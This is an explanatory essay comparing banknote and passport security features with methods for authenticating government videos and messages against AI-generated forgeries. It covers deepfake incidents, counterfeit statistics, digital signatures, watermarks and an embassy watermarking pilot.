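# What banknote and passport security teaches about authenticating government communications

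## How banknotes, passports and official messages show where they come from

Authentication means establishing that an item comes from the body whose name it bears. Central banks and passport offices do this by building security features into every note and booklet. A security feature is a property of the genuine item that is easy to check and hard to imitate, such as a watermark, an image formed by varying the thickness of the paper. Governments now face the same task with official content, meaning any video, image, recording, document or message that a public body issues in its own name. Generative AI has made such content easy to imitate. It is still unclear how far the methods that keep counterfeit money rare can help governments authenticate it.

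On 5 June 2023, television channels and radio stations in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border carried a fake emergency address by Vladimir Putin. The Kremlin confirmed that hackers had seized the broadcasts, according to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023). The audience heard that Ukrainian troops had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions and that martial law was in force there. Residents were to "evacuate deeper into Russia" while the whole country mobilised, according to the International Press Institute's alert *Fake Putin speech broadcasted by radio in regions near Ukraine*. Radio Mir, one of the stations, said the intrusion lasted around 40 minutes.

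A sensible viewer in Belgorod would have asked whether the voice and the channel were familiar and whether the story made sense, and all three tests gave the wrong answer. VOA (2023) reported that the voice was very similar to Putin's. The fact-checker Doak (2023) traced the speech to outlets of Mir, a public broadcaster with its headquarters in Moscow. The story was plausible because people had been leaving the border area for days under shelling, with official help. The only check left was to ask somebody else, and officials in Belgorod and Voronezh did put out denials. But the broadcast itself held nothing that a viewer could examine the way a cashier examines a fifty-euro note.

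### Issuer, forger, carrier, checker

Every authentication scheme involves an issuer, a forger, a carrier and a checker. The issuer is the central bank, passport office or ministry that makes the genuine item. The forger makes or alters an item and passes it off as the issuer's. A forgery that uses generative AI to imitate a public body or official is a generative forgery. The carrier stands between the issuer and the public, and may be a shop handing out change, a traveller with a passport, a television station, a social media platform or an app. The checker is the person or machine that decides whether to accept the item at the point of use, such as a till, border gate or phone screen.

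It hardly matters who hands over a banknote, because the evidence is in the note, and the same test can be used whether it came from a stranger or a bank teller. Most people, however, judge a message by who or what delivers it, and the hackers of June 2023 exploited this habit.

Hackers exploited it again on 1 November 2026, this time without using anyone's face. Late that Sunday, Ukraine's Air Alert app sent out false warnings of radiation, a chemical attack and street fighting in Kyiv. The app has official backing and had 6.6 million active users in January 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*. Antoniuk, a reporter who received several of the alerts, found that they looked genuine and came with the app's familiar voice. Their use of Russian gave them away, because Ukrainian law requires Ukrainian in all official communications, as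 the country's air force soon pointed out on Telegram. AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026) quotes Kyiv residents who had guessed as much and stayed calm. Their calm depended on the forger's carelessness or indifference, and a better-prepared forger would have written in Ukrainian.

Hours later a Kyiv-based group did the same to the app of Russia's emergencies ministry. The ministry asked the public to trust only official sources, meaning its website and social media accounts. That was reasonable advice that night, and Ukrainian officials likewise pointed people to sirens and a separate city app. But the ministry's own app had been an official source until that evening. If the channel is the only evidence of origin, a forger who gets into it gains its credibility, and the issuer can only send people to another channel and hope that it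 has not been compromised.

### What a checker can examine today

The European Central Bank (ECB) teaches the public to "feel, look and tilt" a euro note: feel the paper and raised print, look at the note against the light, and tilt it to see certain elements change. It advises anyone still in doubt to compare the note with one they know is genuine. Shops and banks can rely on machines that the euro area's central banks have tested. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 14 counterfeits detected for every million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest rates since the euro began. The figure excludes undetected counterfeits, but the release describes most of those detected as easy to spot, with no security features or very poor imitations of them.

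Passports use the same kinds of security features as banknotes. *Identity Document and Banknote Security Forensics* (Centeno, Terrades and colleagues, 2019) sorts the features of both into three groups: the material of the document, the inks, and the printing, which in a passport includes the holder's personal details. A passport must also belong to the person presenting it, so the officer compares the person's face with the photograph. Recent passports add a chip whose contents the issuing state has digitally signed. Centeno and colleagues write that making a fake passport is easy, but making one good enough to fool professional border control is very hard. They also note that most people have had no training in checking either kind of document, which makes a method as short as the ECB's useful.

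An official video has its own visible marks, such as a crest, a lectern, a familiar face or an account name, none of which is hard to imitate. In 2026 a fake advisory from Tate Reeves, the governor of Mississippi, circulated on social media, restricting trail rides, bonfires and other outdoor gatherings. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, records that the forger included state seals, agency identifiers, an invented signature and a QR code that the state's public safety department urged people not to scan. In the Philippines, forgers used no government insignia and instead had AI-generated newsreaders announce a lockdown that nobody had ordered. Fact-checkers at Vera Files could point to the logo of Google's video generator in the corner, but, like the Russian-language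 alerts in Kyiv, that clue was there only because the forgers had left it.

The ECB advises people to compare a doubtful banknote with a good one, and they can usually find another note in a wallet. Official messages are harder to check this way. Centeno and colleagues report that people have an extremely limited ability to spot a doctored image without the original beside it. The only thing to compare a minister's new statement with is the version on the ministry's own website, if the ministry has posted one and the viewer thinks to look. This check is slow, but it is currently the best one most people have.

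Software is beginning to be able to check where official messages come from. Content Credentials are signed information about a file's origin and edits, attached to the file under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body. In October 2026 the British government announced in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* that it was trialling them on some of its own output. The US military's public media library already displays them, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). There are still few tools. C2PA opened a product testing programme in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by mid-May 2026. The larger gap was in getting credentials to viewers. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Beaty, 2025) found that social media platforms had made minimal use of them, and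 called on public agencies to commit to publishing credentialed images.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Passport chips and Content Credentials both rest on four ideas. Suppose a ministry publishes a ninety-second video ordering people out of a flood plain.

A **hash** is a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one sentence or a feature film. The same file always gives the same hash. Change one frame and the hash comes out completely different, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. The hash can therefore stand in for the video. (It differs from a fingerprint, which describes how content looks or sounds and so stays roughly the same when somebody compresses or crops the file.)

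A **key pair** is two long numbers that a program generates together. The ministry keeps the secret key to itself and publishes the public key. No practical computation can derive the secret key from the public one.

To make a **digital signature**, the ministry's software combines the secret key with the hash of the video:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the video)

The viewer's software computes the hash afresh from the copy it has received, and then runs a second calculation, which needs no secret:

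Verify(public key, hash of the copy, signature) = yes or no

A digital signature passes the check only if the copy matches the original byte for byte and the signature came from the matching secret key. A handwritten signature looks much the same on every document, so a forger can copy it from one page and paste it onto another. A digital signature depends on the content, so if a forger moves a ministry's signature from a real flood video to a fake one, the hashes differ and the check fails.

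The viewer also needs to know whose public key it is. A forger could generate a key pair, sign a fake video with it and publish the public key under the ministry's name. A **certificate** guards against this. It is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given body, issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that verifies such claims. The viewer's software accepts certificates only from authorities on its trust list. In C2PA's guidance, a credential is "valid" if it is intact and "trusted" if its signer is also on the C2PA list.

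Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, uses two certificates. One covers the record of a file's origin and edits. The other, under the rules of a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, identifies Suspilne as the publisher. The publisher's identity is the most important information for checking whether a message is really from the government, since a perfect editing history from an unknown signer would not help much.

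For this to work, the ministry must keep its private key secret and somebody must decide who belongs on the trust list, but the viewer doesn't have to judge a face or a voice.

### Three ways in which a message is unlike a banknote

A banknote is a scarce object that is illegal to copy, so its security features are designed to make copies fail. A ministry that issues an evacuation order wants broadcasters, neighbours and relatives to copy it as widely as they can, and a perfect copy is as genuine as the original, so difficulty of copying is useless as a test. A digital signature suits the order better than a paper watermark would, because an exact copy of the file verifies just as the original does. But copies are seldom exact. According to C2PA's guidance, taking a screenshot or exporting a file through the wrong tool can strip out the credentials, and those are ordinary ways to share things.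 Passports fall in between, since each is a single object but the signed data in its chip can be copied exactly.

*Coverage* is the share of an issuer's genuine output that carries the security feature. Every genuine euro note has the features of its series, so a cashier can tell that a note without them is counterfeit. Most official content carries no signature. The British trial covers some of one government's material, and everything that ministries published before such trials is unsigned. For now, a viewer who finds no credentials on a video attributed to a ministry learns very little about whether it is genuine.

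A genuine message can be false, whereas a genuine fifty-euro note is worth fifty euros because it is genuine. A cashier who has confirmed where the note came from has nothing else to check. In 2026 Donald Trump published an AI-generated video of a US attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, when no authority had confirmed any such attack. The case appears in OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that does not represent the organisation's official views. A signature on that video would have verified, because it did come from Trump. Beaty notes that official government channels have posted AI-made misinformation in several recent conflicts, sometimes on purpose. A true message can also go out of date, which a banknote in circulation does not. For example, a properly signed evacuation order from last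 year may no longer apply.

The next sections cover an issuer's tasks roughly in the order they arise. They start with measuring forgery, choosing layers of protection, signing, guarding keys and blank documents, and the controls that manufacturers build into copiers and image generators. They then cover teaching the public, checking at the point of use, interpreting a missing or valid signature, and responding when a forgery gets through. The last section discusses which of these strategies also apply to official communications.

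## Finding out who forges and how often

To spend sensibly on security features, an issuer has to know how much forgery there is and who is behind it. Central banks can answer both questions fairly well, mainly because banknotes come back to them. Shops deposit their takings at commercial banks, which pass surplus notes on to the central bank, where machines check them. In 2025 banks returned 24.5 billion notes to the euro area's national central banks, according to the ECB's annual report. About 31.3 billion were in circulation at the end of that year.

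Anyone who finds a suspect note is supposed to hand it to the police or a bank, which sends it on for analysis. Every EU member state has an analysis centre. These centres and the ECB's own Counterfeit Analysis Centre share a database, according to Banka Slovenije's *The Fight Against Counterfeiting and Statistics on Counterfeits*. The Frankfurt laboratory keeps nearly 1,000 fakes in an iron cabinet that two people must open together, Business Recorder reported. The US Secret Service sorts each counterfeit it receives by the traces that reveal its source, so the laboratory work that produces the count also gives a rough picture of the forgers.

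### Fourteen in a million

The ECB's figure of 14 counterfeits per million notes is a rate in parts per million (ppm), the standard measure of forgery:

ppm = (counterfeits detected in the year ÷ genuine notes in circulation) × 1,000,000

For the euro in 2025 that is 444,000 ÷ 31.3 billion × 1,000,000, or 14.2, which the ECB publishes as 14. The ECB calculates the number of notes in circulation by taking all the notes ever created and subtracting those destroyed and those in central bank vaults, so a note that burned in a house fire still counts as circulating.

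The ECB also publishes each denomination's share of the counterfeits. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 50-euro banknote dominates circulation* gives each denomination's share of the genuine notes, and combining the two sets of figures gives a counterfeiting rate for each denomination.

| Note | Share of counterfeits, 2025 | Share of genuine notes | Approximate ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 3 |
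| €10 | 6.4% | 10.2% | 9 |
| €20 | 27.0% | 16.0% | 24 |
| €50 | 53.2% | 49.2% | 15 |
| €100 | 7.9% | 13.8% | 8 |
| €200 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 17 |
| €500 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 11 to 16 |

(The €500 row shows a range because the newspaper's figures for the number and total value of those notes are inconsistent.) More than half of counterfeits are €50 notes, but so are nearly half of genuine notes. Forgers copy the €20 note most, relative to the number of genuine notes.

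A falling total can also hide a rise in one type of counterfeit. In the first half of 2026, the number of counterfeits in German payments fell by 4.3% compared with the previous half-year, while the number of counterfeit €100 notes rose by 61%, according to the Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation*.

Euro notes cross borders freely, so nobody knows how many are in a single country such as Germany on a given day. The Bundesbank therefore measures counterfeits per inhabitant rather than per note in circulation. It found just under 68,000 counterfeits in 2025, or eight for every 10,000 inhabitants, according to *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*.

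### What the count misses

The ECB's figure misses counterfeits that people recognise but do not hand over, as well as those that nobody recognises. A shopkeeper who finds a fake in the till has good reasons to keep quiet, since the authorities pay no compensation and knowingly passing it on is a crime, as the ECB's *Anti-counterfeiting* page warns. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) was written by a committee advising the US government's banknote printer. The committee believed that many people would sooner destroy a fake, or keep it as a souvenir, than call the police. It also heard from manufacturers that some retailers avoided buying counterfeit detectors because they did not want to deal with the fakes their cashiers had already accepted.

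The Secret Service estimated at the time that up to five times as much counterfeit currency was in circulation as it recovered each year. Even on the pessimistic assumption that a multiple of five holds for the euro today, about 2.2 million counterfeits would be circulating, or 71 for every million genuine notes. The estimate is two decades old and concerns dollars.

Published counterfeiting rates need checking before anyone quotes them. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) gives a rate of five counterfeits per million notes for the dollar, against 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar, which was then in the middle of a counterfeiting crisis. The US figure is probably far too low. The same report gives totals of $61 million in fakes passed in 2005 and $720 billion in circulation, which is 85 counterfeit dollars per million. Both rates could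 be right only if the average fake had 17 times the face value of the average genuine note. That is impossible, because the $20 bill was the most counterfeited note in the United States and no note in use was worth more than $100.

There is a subtler limitation. The ppm figure divides a year's detections by a stock of notes, so it does not directly measure how many fakes are passing from hand to hand at any moment. That depends on how long each one lasts, and the 2007 committee built a simple model of it. When the fakes entering circulation balance those leaving it, the model's assumptions give

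y = s(ρ − c) ÷ (β + θ(1 − s))

where y is the value of fakes in circulation, ρ the value that counterfeiters make in a year, c the value that police seize before anyone spends it, and s the share of attempts to pass a fake that succeed. Each circulating fake faces θ further attempts a year, and β is the rate at which bank machines remove fakes.

The committee used the model to compare two imaginary security features. One deters only 10% of counterfeiting but stops 90% of attempts to pass a fake, and the other does the reverse. The percentages add up to the same total, but in the model the first feature leaves about a third as much fake money in circulation, because a fake has to get past somebody each time it changes hands. The committee offered this as an illustration, not a basis for policy, since nobody had measured most of the quantities, including s.

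### Five kinds of counterfeiter

The two National Research Council reports sort counterfeiters into five classes. The primitive counterfeiter alters a genuine note by hand, such as by pasting new numbers onto a $10 bill. The opportunist, whom the 2006 report calls a hobbyist, is typically about 18 and prints a few notes at a time on home or office equipment. The petty criminal uses much the same equipment but continues counterfeiting, sometimes for years. Professional criminals have printing presses, trained staff and a distribution network. A state can reproduce the issuing government's printing processes, and may be less interested in profit than in damaging confidence in the currency.

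The Secret Service's figures for 2005 show how differently these classes of counterfeiter behave. The figures group opportunists with petty criminals, and primitive counterfeiters made too little to register.

| Class | Passed to the public | Seized before passing | Defence that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist and petty criminal | $31.4 million | $7.4 million | Features a cashier can check; controls in printers and software |
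| Professional criminal | $24.3 million | $22.1 million | Police work; features that machines read |
| State | $5.3 million | $5.6 million | Central bank machines; police and political pressure |

Police intercepted roughly half of the detected counterfeits from professionals and states, but only a fifth of those from amateurs. Amateurs print what they need and spend it themselves, so police have no warehouse to raid. The place to stop them is therefore the till, where a cashier who glances at the watermark will usually spot the fake. Many amateurs now make little effort to copy real notes. The Bundesbank reports counterfeits marked "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy", and some people still accept them.

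The 2007 committee judged that the features then on US notes did not significantly deter the top two classes of forger. But those forgers stockpile and ship in bulk, which exposes them to the police. The best-known state forgery is the "supernote", a near-perfect $100 bill that the US government attributes to North Korea. Even so, an experienced cash handler was the first to notice a flaw in it, because the note felt wrong.

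### Who forges official content

Counterfeiters can be classified by their equipment. Forgers of official content no longer can, because the tools for faking a convincing face or voice are cheap and an amateur can use the same ones as an intelligence service. It is more useful to classify these forgers by their targets and what they want from those targets.

Some forgers put a fake notice in front of the public, as with the false Mississippi advisory and the Philippine lockdown videos described earlier. They most resemble the opportunist who copies banknotes on a printer. Nobody has published a count of how many people saw or obeyed either fake. A prompt denial and an original that is easy to find are probably enough in most such cases.

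Other forgers want small sums from many people. On 19 October 2026 the Indian government's cybercrime centre warned about Facebook and Instagram advertisements containing deepfake videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the finance minister and state chief ministers. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reports that the videos promoted welfare schemes that do not exist and that victims lost money through UPI, India's instant payment system. The centre had detected a rise in this kind of fraud, but the total loss and the number of viewers are unknown. These forgers depend on an advertising platform and on accounts that can receive money, so the companies that run those services are better placed to stop them than viewers are.

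Forgers can also concentrate on one person. The Singapore Police Force (2026) described such a case in May. A man received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of the secretary to the cabinet, then an email asking for urgent funds in connection with the Strait of Hormuz, with a letter of guarantee attached that bore the signature of the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and then joined a Zoom call with AI fabrications of Wong and other officials. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) adds that the country's president and foreign dignitaries also seemed to be on the call, and that a fake lawyer then took over. The victim lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

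A security feature on the government's published videos would not have protected him, because the fraud didn't involve one. The email came from a private webmail address, which was a clue, but the non-disclosure agreement gave him a reason not to ask anyone. The defence against this kind of fraud is a call to the cabinet office on a number found independently, or a bank that questions a very large transfer before making it.

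Forgers can use the same method to get information. In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages on the Signal app. A State Department cable the following month listed at least five targets, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. No money was at stake, but deceiving just one of them could have mattered more than a fake video with a million views. Officials need an agreed way to confirm one another's identity, much as they would for a classified call.

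Other forgers want to change what a population believes. In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels carried deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The distribution suggests a political aim but doesn't prove that a state made the videos. Like the counterfeiting state, this forger doesn't need a profit and won't stop because a scheme makes forgery more expensive. Signed originals would help journalists refute the clips quickly, but they would do less for subscribers to a hostile channel, who are unlikely to check.

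### Why official content has no ppm

In its annual report for 2025, the ECB counts counterfeit banknotes to the nearest thousand, a kind of statistic that is a century old. It also describes fake accounts and deepfake videos of its president and other board members, and says that such incidents are increasing, but gives no number.

There is no count of forged government communications because, unlike banknotes, they don't return to an issuer who could check them. A shop has to pay its notes into a bank to get credit for them, so the notes are checked even if the shop has no interest in counterfeiting. A viewer has no reason to return a video to a ministry, and a copy in a private chat may never reach anyone who would recognise it as fake.

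The denominator is no easier to measure. A ministry knows how many videos it has published but not how many copies, clips and screen recordings exist. It is also unclear what should count as one item. Only one person can hold a fake note at a time, whereas the clips of the Ukrainian lawmakers were on thousands of screens at once, and viewers could share them and still keep them. The committee's model fails here too, because it assumes that a fake remains a single fake when it changes hands.

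Even a perfect count of forged government communications would be a poor guide to harm. A counterfeit note costs its last holder the face value, so the number of fakes tracks the damage reasonably well. In Germany, 68,000 counterfeit notes caused €4 million in losses in 2025, about €59 each. One forged video call in Singapore cost a victim nearly as much as all those notes combined. OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026) records that call as one entry in its incident monitor, where a false notice that nobody obeyed would also be one entry.

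### What an issuer can count instead

A communications office can still measure forgery if it treats each number as a minimum and collects it the same way every year.

Public reports of forgeries are the closest equivalent to counterfeit notes handed in. The office needs one well-known address for them and a rule for deciding when two clips count as the same forgery. It can then publish the number of distinct forgeries reported per 10,000 inhabitants, the denominator the Bundesbank uses for counterfeit notes. Reports also rise when more people hear about the address, so a successful publicity campaign can look like an increase in forgery. To check for this, the office could search the same platforms with the same terms every month.

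The office can also use two independent lists to estimate how many forgeries both have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the public reports 40 forgeries and the office's own search finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The search caught 12 of the 40 that the public reported, or 30%. If it catches about 30% of all forgeries, its 30 finds imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so both missed about 42. The estimate will usually be too low, because a widely shared forgery is likely to end up on both lists and an obscure one on neither. Central banks face the same problem, and *Counterfeiting* (2004), a Bank of Canada working paper by John Chant, proposed a way to estimate how many fake notes were still in circulation.

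**Time to detection** runs from the first known posting to the moment the issuer learns of it. The office should separately record how long it then took to publish a correction, since slow detection and a slow press office need different remedies. The median is more informative than the average, because a single forgery that went unnoticed for a year would distort the average.

**Views before correction** show how far a forgery spread before anyone contradicted it. The figure of 130,000 for the Ukrainian clips covers a fixed two weeks, so it doesn't show how quickly the clips were corrected. Platforms' view counts include repeat viewings and people who were never fooled, and they leave out private messages.

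Figures for **money lost** come from the police and the banks. The Secret Service usefully counts counterfeits seized separately from counterfeits passed, and a government could do the same with attempted and completed fraud. If attempts rise while losses stay flat, the defences are probably working, but loss figures alone would look the same in a year with few attempts.

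## Choosing layers of protection for different checkers

A shopper checks a banknote by sight and touch. A cashier may also have a lamp, and a central bank has sorting machines and a laboratory. Central banks therefore choose features for each group of checkers separately. The industry grades features on a scale that Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* credits to the ECB. Anyone can check a level 1 feature unaided, while a level 2 feature requires a simple tool or reader. Level 3 features are generally rare chemicals that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify, and level 4 features require forensic examination. Central banks largely handle levels 3 and 4, so in practice a note has three lines of defence: the public, people with a tool, and the central bank.

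### What fingers and eyes can check

Raised print comes from a process called intaglio. The printer engraves the design into a metal plate, fills the grooves with ink, wipes the surface clean and presses paper onto the plate with a force of about a tonne per centimetre. Centeno and colleagues explain that the pressure forces the paper into the grooves, so a finger feels both the deformed paper and the thick ink on top.

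Watermarks and security threads both become part of the paper as it is made. To form a watermark, a cylinder covered in wire mesh embossed with the design turns in a vat of cotton pulp. More fibre settles in the hollows of the mesh than elsewhere, so the finished sheet is thicker there and looks darker against the light. A "windowed" security thread runs in and out of the paper's surface, so it looks like a row of dashes when the paper is lying flat and a continuous line when it is held up to the light.

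Other features change as the note tilts. Colour-changing ink contains flecks of metallic film that reflect different colours at different angles. On current euro notes, it turns the number in the bottom left corner from emerald green to deep blue, according to the Bundesbank. A hologram is a pattern of microscopic ridges, usually backed by a thin layer of metal, that sends a different image or colour in each direction. A micro-lens strip has a layer of tiny lenses over even smaller images. Tilting it changes which part of each image the lenses magnify, so the picture seems to move. The US $100 note has such a strip, woven into the paper rather than printed on it, according to the U.S. Currency Education Program.

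Polymer notes are made of plastic film, so a printer can leave part of the note clear as a window. Euro notes are paper, but those of €20 and above have a window in their foil stripe. When you hold the note against the light, the window turns transparent and shows a portrait of Europa, a figure from Greek mythology.

All these features look or feel different when the light, angle or touch changes, whereas a scanner records one flat view. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that flat printed images would protect US notes less and less as home printers improved. It thought that features seen against the light, or with complex optical effects, would be substantially harder for amateurs to copy and costly for professionals.

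### What takes a lamp or a machine

Fluorescent inks and fibres absorb ultraviolet light and emit visible light. Under an ultraviolet lamp, the stars of the European flag on a euro note glow yellow, while the paper stays dull because security paper lacks the brighteners used in office paper. A magnifying glass shows that some fine lines are lettering. Infrared devices pick out the value and the serial number on the back of the note. Other inks contain magnetic particles that machines can read. Central banks publish little about the features that only their own machines use.

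A detection tool can make an untrained checker less accurate. In 2006 the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), tested how well shop staff could tell real euro notes from counterfeits. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (de Heij, 2010), a study by a DNB banknote designer, reports that staff with an ultraviolet lamp but no training did clearly worse than staff without a lamp. It also reports that counterfeiters were targeting shops with fakes whose ultraviolet features looked as good as the real ones, or better. An untrained cashier who sees a note glow probably takes that as proof that it is real. An issuer that relies on a level 2 feature therefore has to pay for training too.

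In passports, watermarks, random fibres, raised print, holograms and colour-changing ink work as they do in banknotes. The British National Document Fraud Unit's *Guidance on examining identity documents* recommends a magnifier, an ultraviolet lamp and a torch for checking them. But passport offices also have to worry that somebody may alter a genuine booklet by changing the photograph or the date of birth. Some features therefore tie the personal details to the booklet. In one older British design, described in *Basic passport checks*, a holographic patch the size of the photograph sits under the laminate, a laser has punched a patterned hole through the pages, and the white stitching glows yellow under ultraviolet light. On plastic data pages, a laser burns the portrait into the material, so the picture has only greys and browns.

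### Why several features are safer than one

De Heij argues that three features for each group of checkers are generally enough. Suppose a forger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing any one feature well. If the three are independent, the chance of reproducing all of them well is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

DNB considered a guilder note with those odds safe. However, both the 1 in 1,000 figure and the independence of the features are assumptions. A forger who buys a better press will probably improve several features at once, so the real odds are likely to be shorter.

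The counterfeits themselves are better evidence. From 2006 DNB scored the ten types of fake euro note that shops and the public accepted most often. Each of the six public features scored zero if it was missing, one if it was imitated poorly and two if it was imitated well. By 2010 no counterfeit had scored more than 10 out of 12, and the average was about 6.5 and falling. So even the best fake had at least one feature missing or two done badly. Somebody who checked several features had a good chance of finding a bad one, which is why the Bank of Finland's *Recognition of banknotes* tells people never to rely on just one.

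Different kinds of counterfeits also tend to be caught at different stages of checking. The National Research Council found in 2007 that people detect most amateur fakes at or near the till, and that such fakes rarely pass more than once. It expected petty criminals, who share techniques online, to be the first to challenge automatic readers. State-made "supernotes" would fool most cash handlers and even some machines, but the Federal Reserve could still identify them. Without its machines, a supernote might circulate until it wore out.

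Later checks catch many forged banknotes. In 2013 Timmermans put the share of forged euro notes detected by professional cash handlers, such as private sorting centres, at over 95%. Most of those notes had presumably already got past somebody at a till.

When one feature fails, the issuer can replace it and keep the rest. After forgers first copied Dutch banknotes in 1836, DNB changed the watermark and left the printed design alone. De Heij also suggests holding some public features in reserve. A central bank might teach people three features, for example, and keep two more back until forgers are copying the first three heavily. He also prefers features that only a paper mill or a banknote printer can make. Holograms have lost some of their value because greetings-card and packaging companies now use the technology.

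### What a feature costs

De Heij estimated in 2010 that a €50 note cost about 7 cents to make. One pass through an offset press, the kind used for most commercial printing, added 13 features for about 0.9 cents, or 0.07 cents each. Features in the paper, such as the watermark and thread, averaged 0.11 cents each. The colour-changing ink needed its own printing step and cost one cent. Putting the ink on all 31.3 billion euro notes in circulation at the end of 2025 would cost about €313 million at that price.

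DNB's 2006 tests suggest that colour-changing ink was poor value. Whether people accepted a fake depended most on how well the forger had imitated the raised print, the thread and the watermark. The quality of the ink made little difference, and de Heij takes this to mean that hardly anyone checked it. He proposed approving a feature if it costs less than 5% of the price of the note and rejecting it if it costs more than 10%. The ink did not meet this standard.

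Security features also have to share limited space and attention. Some banknotes have shrunk by more than half over the years, yet the first euro series had 37 features by DNB's count, because each national central bank could keep its own. DNB had capped its guilder notes at 20 features, with four for the public and three for shops. The Dutch could remember about 2.5 features on average, and very few people could name four.

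Checkers also have very little time. According to de Heij, a shop handles around 120 notes a day and needs a check that takes under two seconds. A member of the public receives one or two notes, seldom wants to check them, and will spend six seconds at most. Cary Quinn, a security feature designer who writes for the document-checking company Keesing Technologies, says that more secure features are generally harder to verify. The watermark is an exception. De Heij concludes that central banks should design for shops first, because a trained cashier stops far more fakes than a shopper does.

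### Layers for official content

A ministry can protect a video or photograph with a visible mark, signed metadata such as Content Credentials, an invisible watermark, a fingerprint database and a public list of what it has issued.

An **invisible watermark** is a signal hidden in the content itself. In a simple version, software makes thousands of pixels very slightly lighter or darker, following a pattern that the detector also uses. The change to any one pixel disappears among the picture's natural variations, but when the detector combines all the pixels, those variations largely cancel out and the pattern adds up. A watermark can therefore survive compression that slightly alters every pixel. It can hold very little information, usually just a number that software uses to look up the full signed record in an online store.

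A **fingerprint** is a description of a file's content that the ministry stores in a database. A checker's software computes the fingerprint of a doubtful copy and searches the database for the nearest match. Fingerprinting doesn't change the original, so a ministry can fingerprint everything in its archive, including videos it published before it had an authentication scheme. However, a forgery made by altering a genuine video may also match the original, so a match can show which original to compare with but cannot establish that the copy is faithful.

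| Layer | Who can check it | What removes it by accident | Can a forger imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark, such as a crest | Anyone | Cropping | Yes, easily |
| Official address or account | Anyone who knows the right one | Downloading and reposting | A lookalike, yes; the real one only by breaking in |
| Signed metadata | Anyone with checking software | Screenshots, conversion to another format, some platforms | Not without the secret key, if the checker looks at who signed |
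| Invisible watermark | Software with the right detector | Heavy cropping or compression, AI editing | Harder than a visible mark, but not proof on its own |
| Fingerprint database | Software with access to the database | Heavy cropping or editing | An altered copy may match the original |
| Public list of what was issued | Anyone online | Nothing, as it does not travel with the copy, but it can be late or offline | Only by breaking into the site or building a lookalike |

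Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and three allied agencies in January 2025 calls the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint "Durable Content Credentials". It describes the method as most mature for images and least tested for text, since a text message often has no file to attach metadata to. The main layers for an emergency text message are therefore the official address and the public list, which must be published before the message is sent.

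A public list costs little and needs no special software. Document checkers already use something similar, the Council of the EU's online register of genuine identity documents, which has photographs of their features, down to which parts of a floral pattern glow under ultraviolet light. That register describes designs, not individual passports, but a ministry can list every item it issues, with the date, the full text or video, and a note when an instruction expires.

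De Heij's advice to design for shops first also applies here, with news editors, fact-checkers and platform staff in the place of shops. They handle many doubtful items a day and can learn to use a detector, so they should probably get the first version of any checking tool, with a simpler one for the public.

### The US Embassy in Guinea

The US Embassy in Conakry, Guinea, has tried several of these layers together. In early 2025, deepfake videos there showed the French ambassador and Guinean politicians in compromising situations, and another video falsely claimed that US forces were training Guinean security forces to attack civilians. The embassy turned to Digimarc, a digital watermarking company. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*, an interview with Digimarc's Dom Guinard, describes the result.

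Before posting a photograph, embassy staff used a Digimarc tool to add Content Credentials and an invisible watermark. They also added a visible line directing people to the embassy's verification page. Many Guineans followed the embassy on Facebook, which stripped the credentials from the file, so the watermark was meant to link the picture back to its credentials. Anyone who doubted a picture had to download it and upload it to the verification page. The page could show that the picture came from the embassy, or that it had valid credentials from somebody else.

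Guinard admits that this is "not the best user experience". Browser extensions can check a picture on a computer, but most Guineans use phones, whose browsers don't easily allow them, and a phone can't point its camera at its own screen. Downloading and uploading takes far longer than the six seconds that de Heij allows for checking a banknote. The embassy ran a campaign called "Verify Before You Share" to teach the procedure.

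There are no published figures on how many people used the page or whether it stopped anyone from sharing a fake. Guinard, whose company supplied the system, mentions only positive comments on the embassy's social media. The pilot protected only still images, mainly those showing US diplomats and officials, although the fakes that prompted it were videos. An embassy photograph without a watermark could still be genuine, and watermarking American pictures could not protect the French ambassador.

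The visible line was sensible, because people can't look for a signal they don't know is there. But anyone can add a line of text to a picture, just as the forger of the Mississippi advisory added a QR code. An issuer therefore has to publicise the address of its verification page separately, so that people don't rely on the one on a doubtful image.

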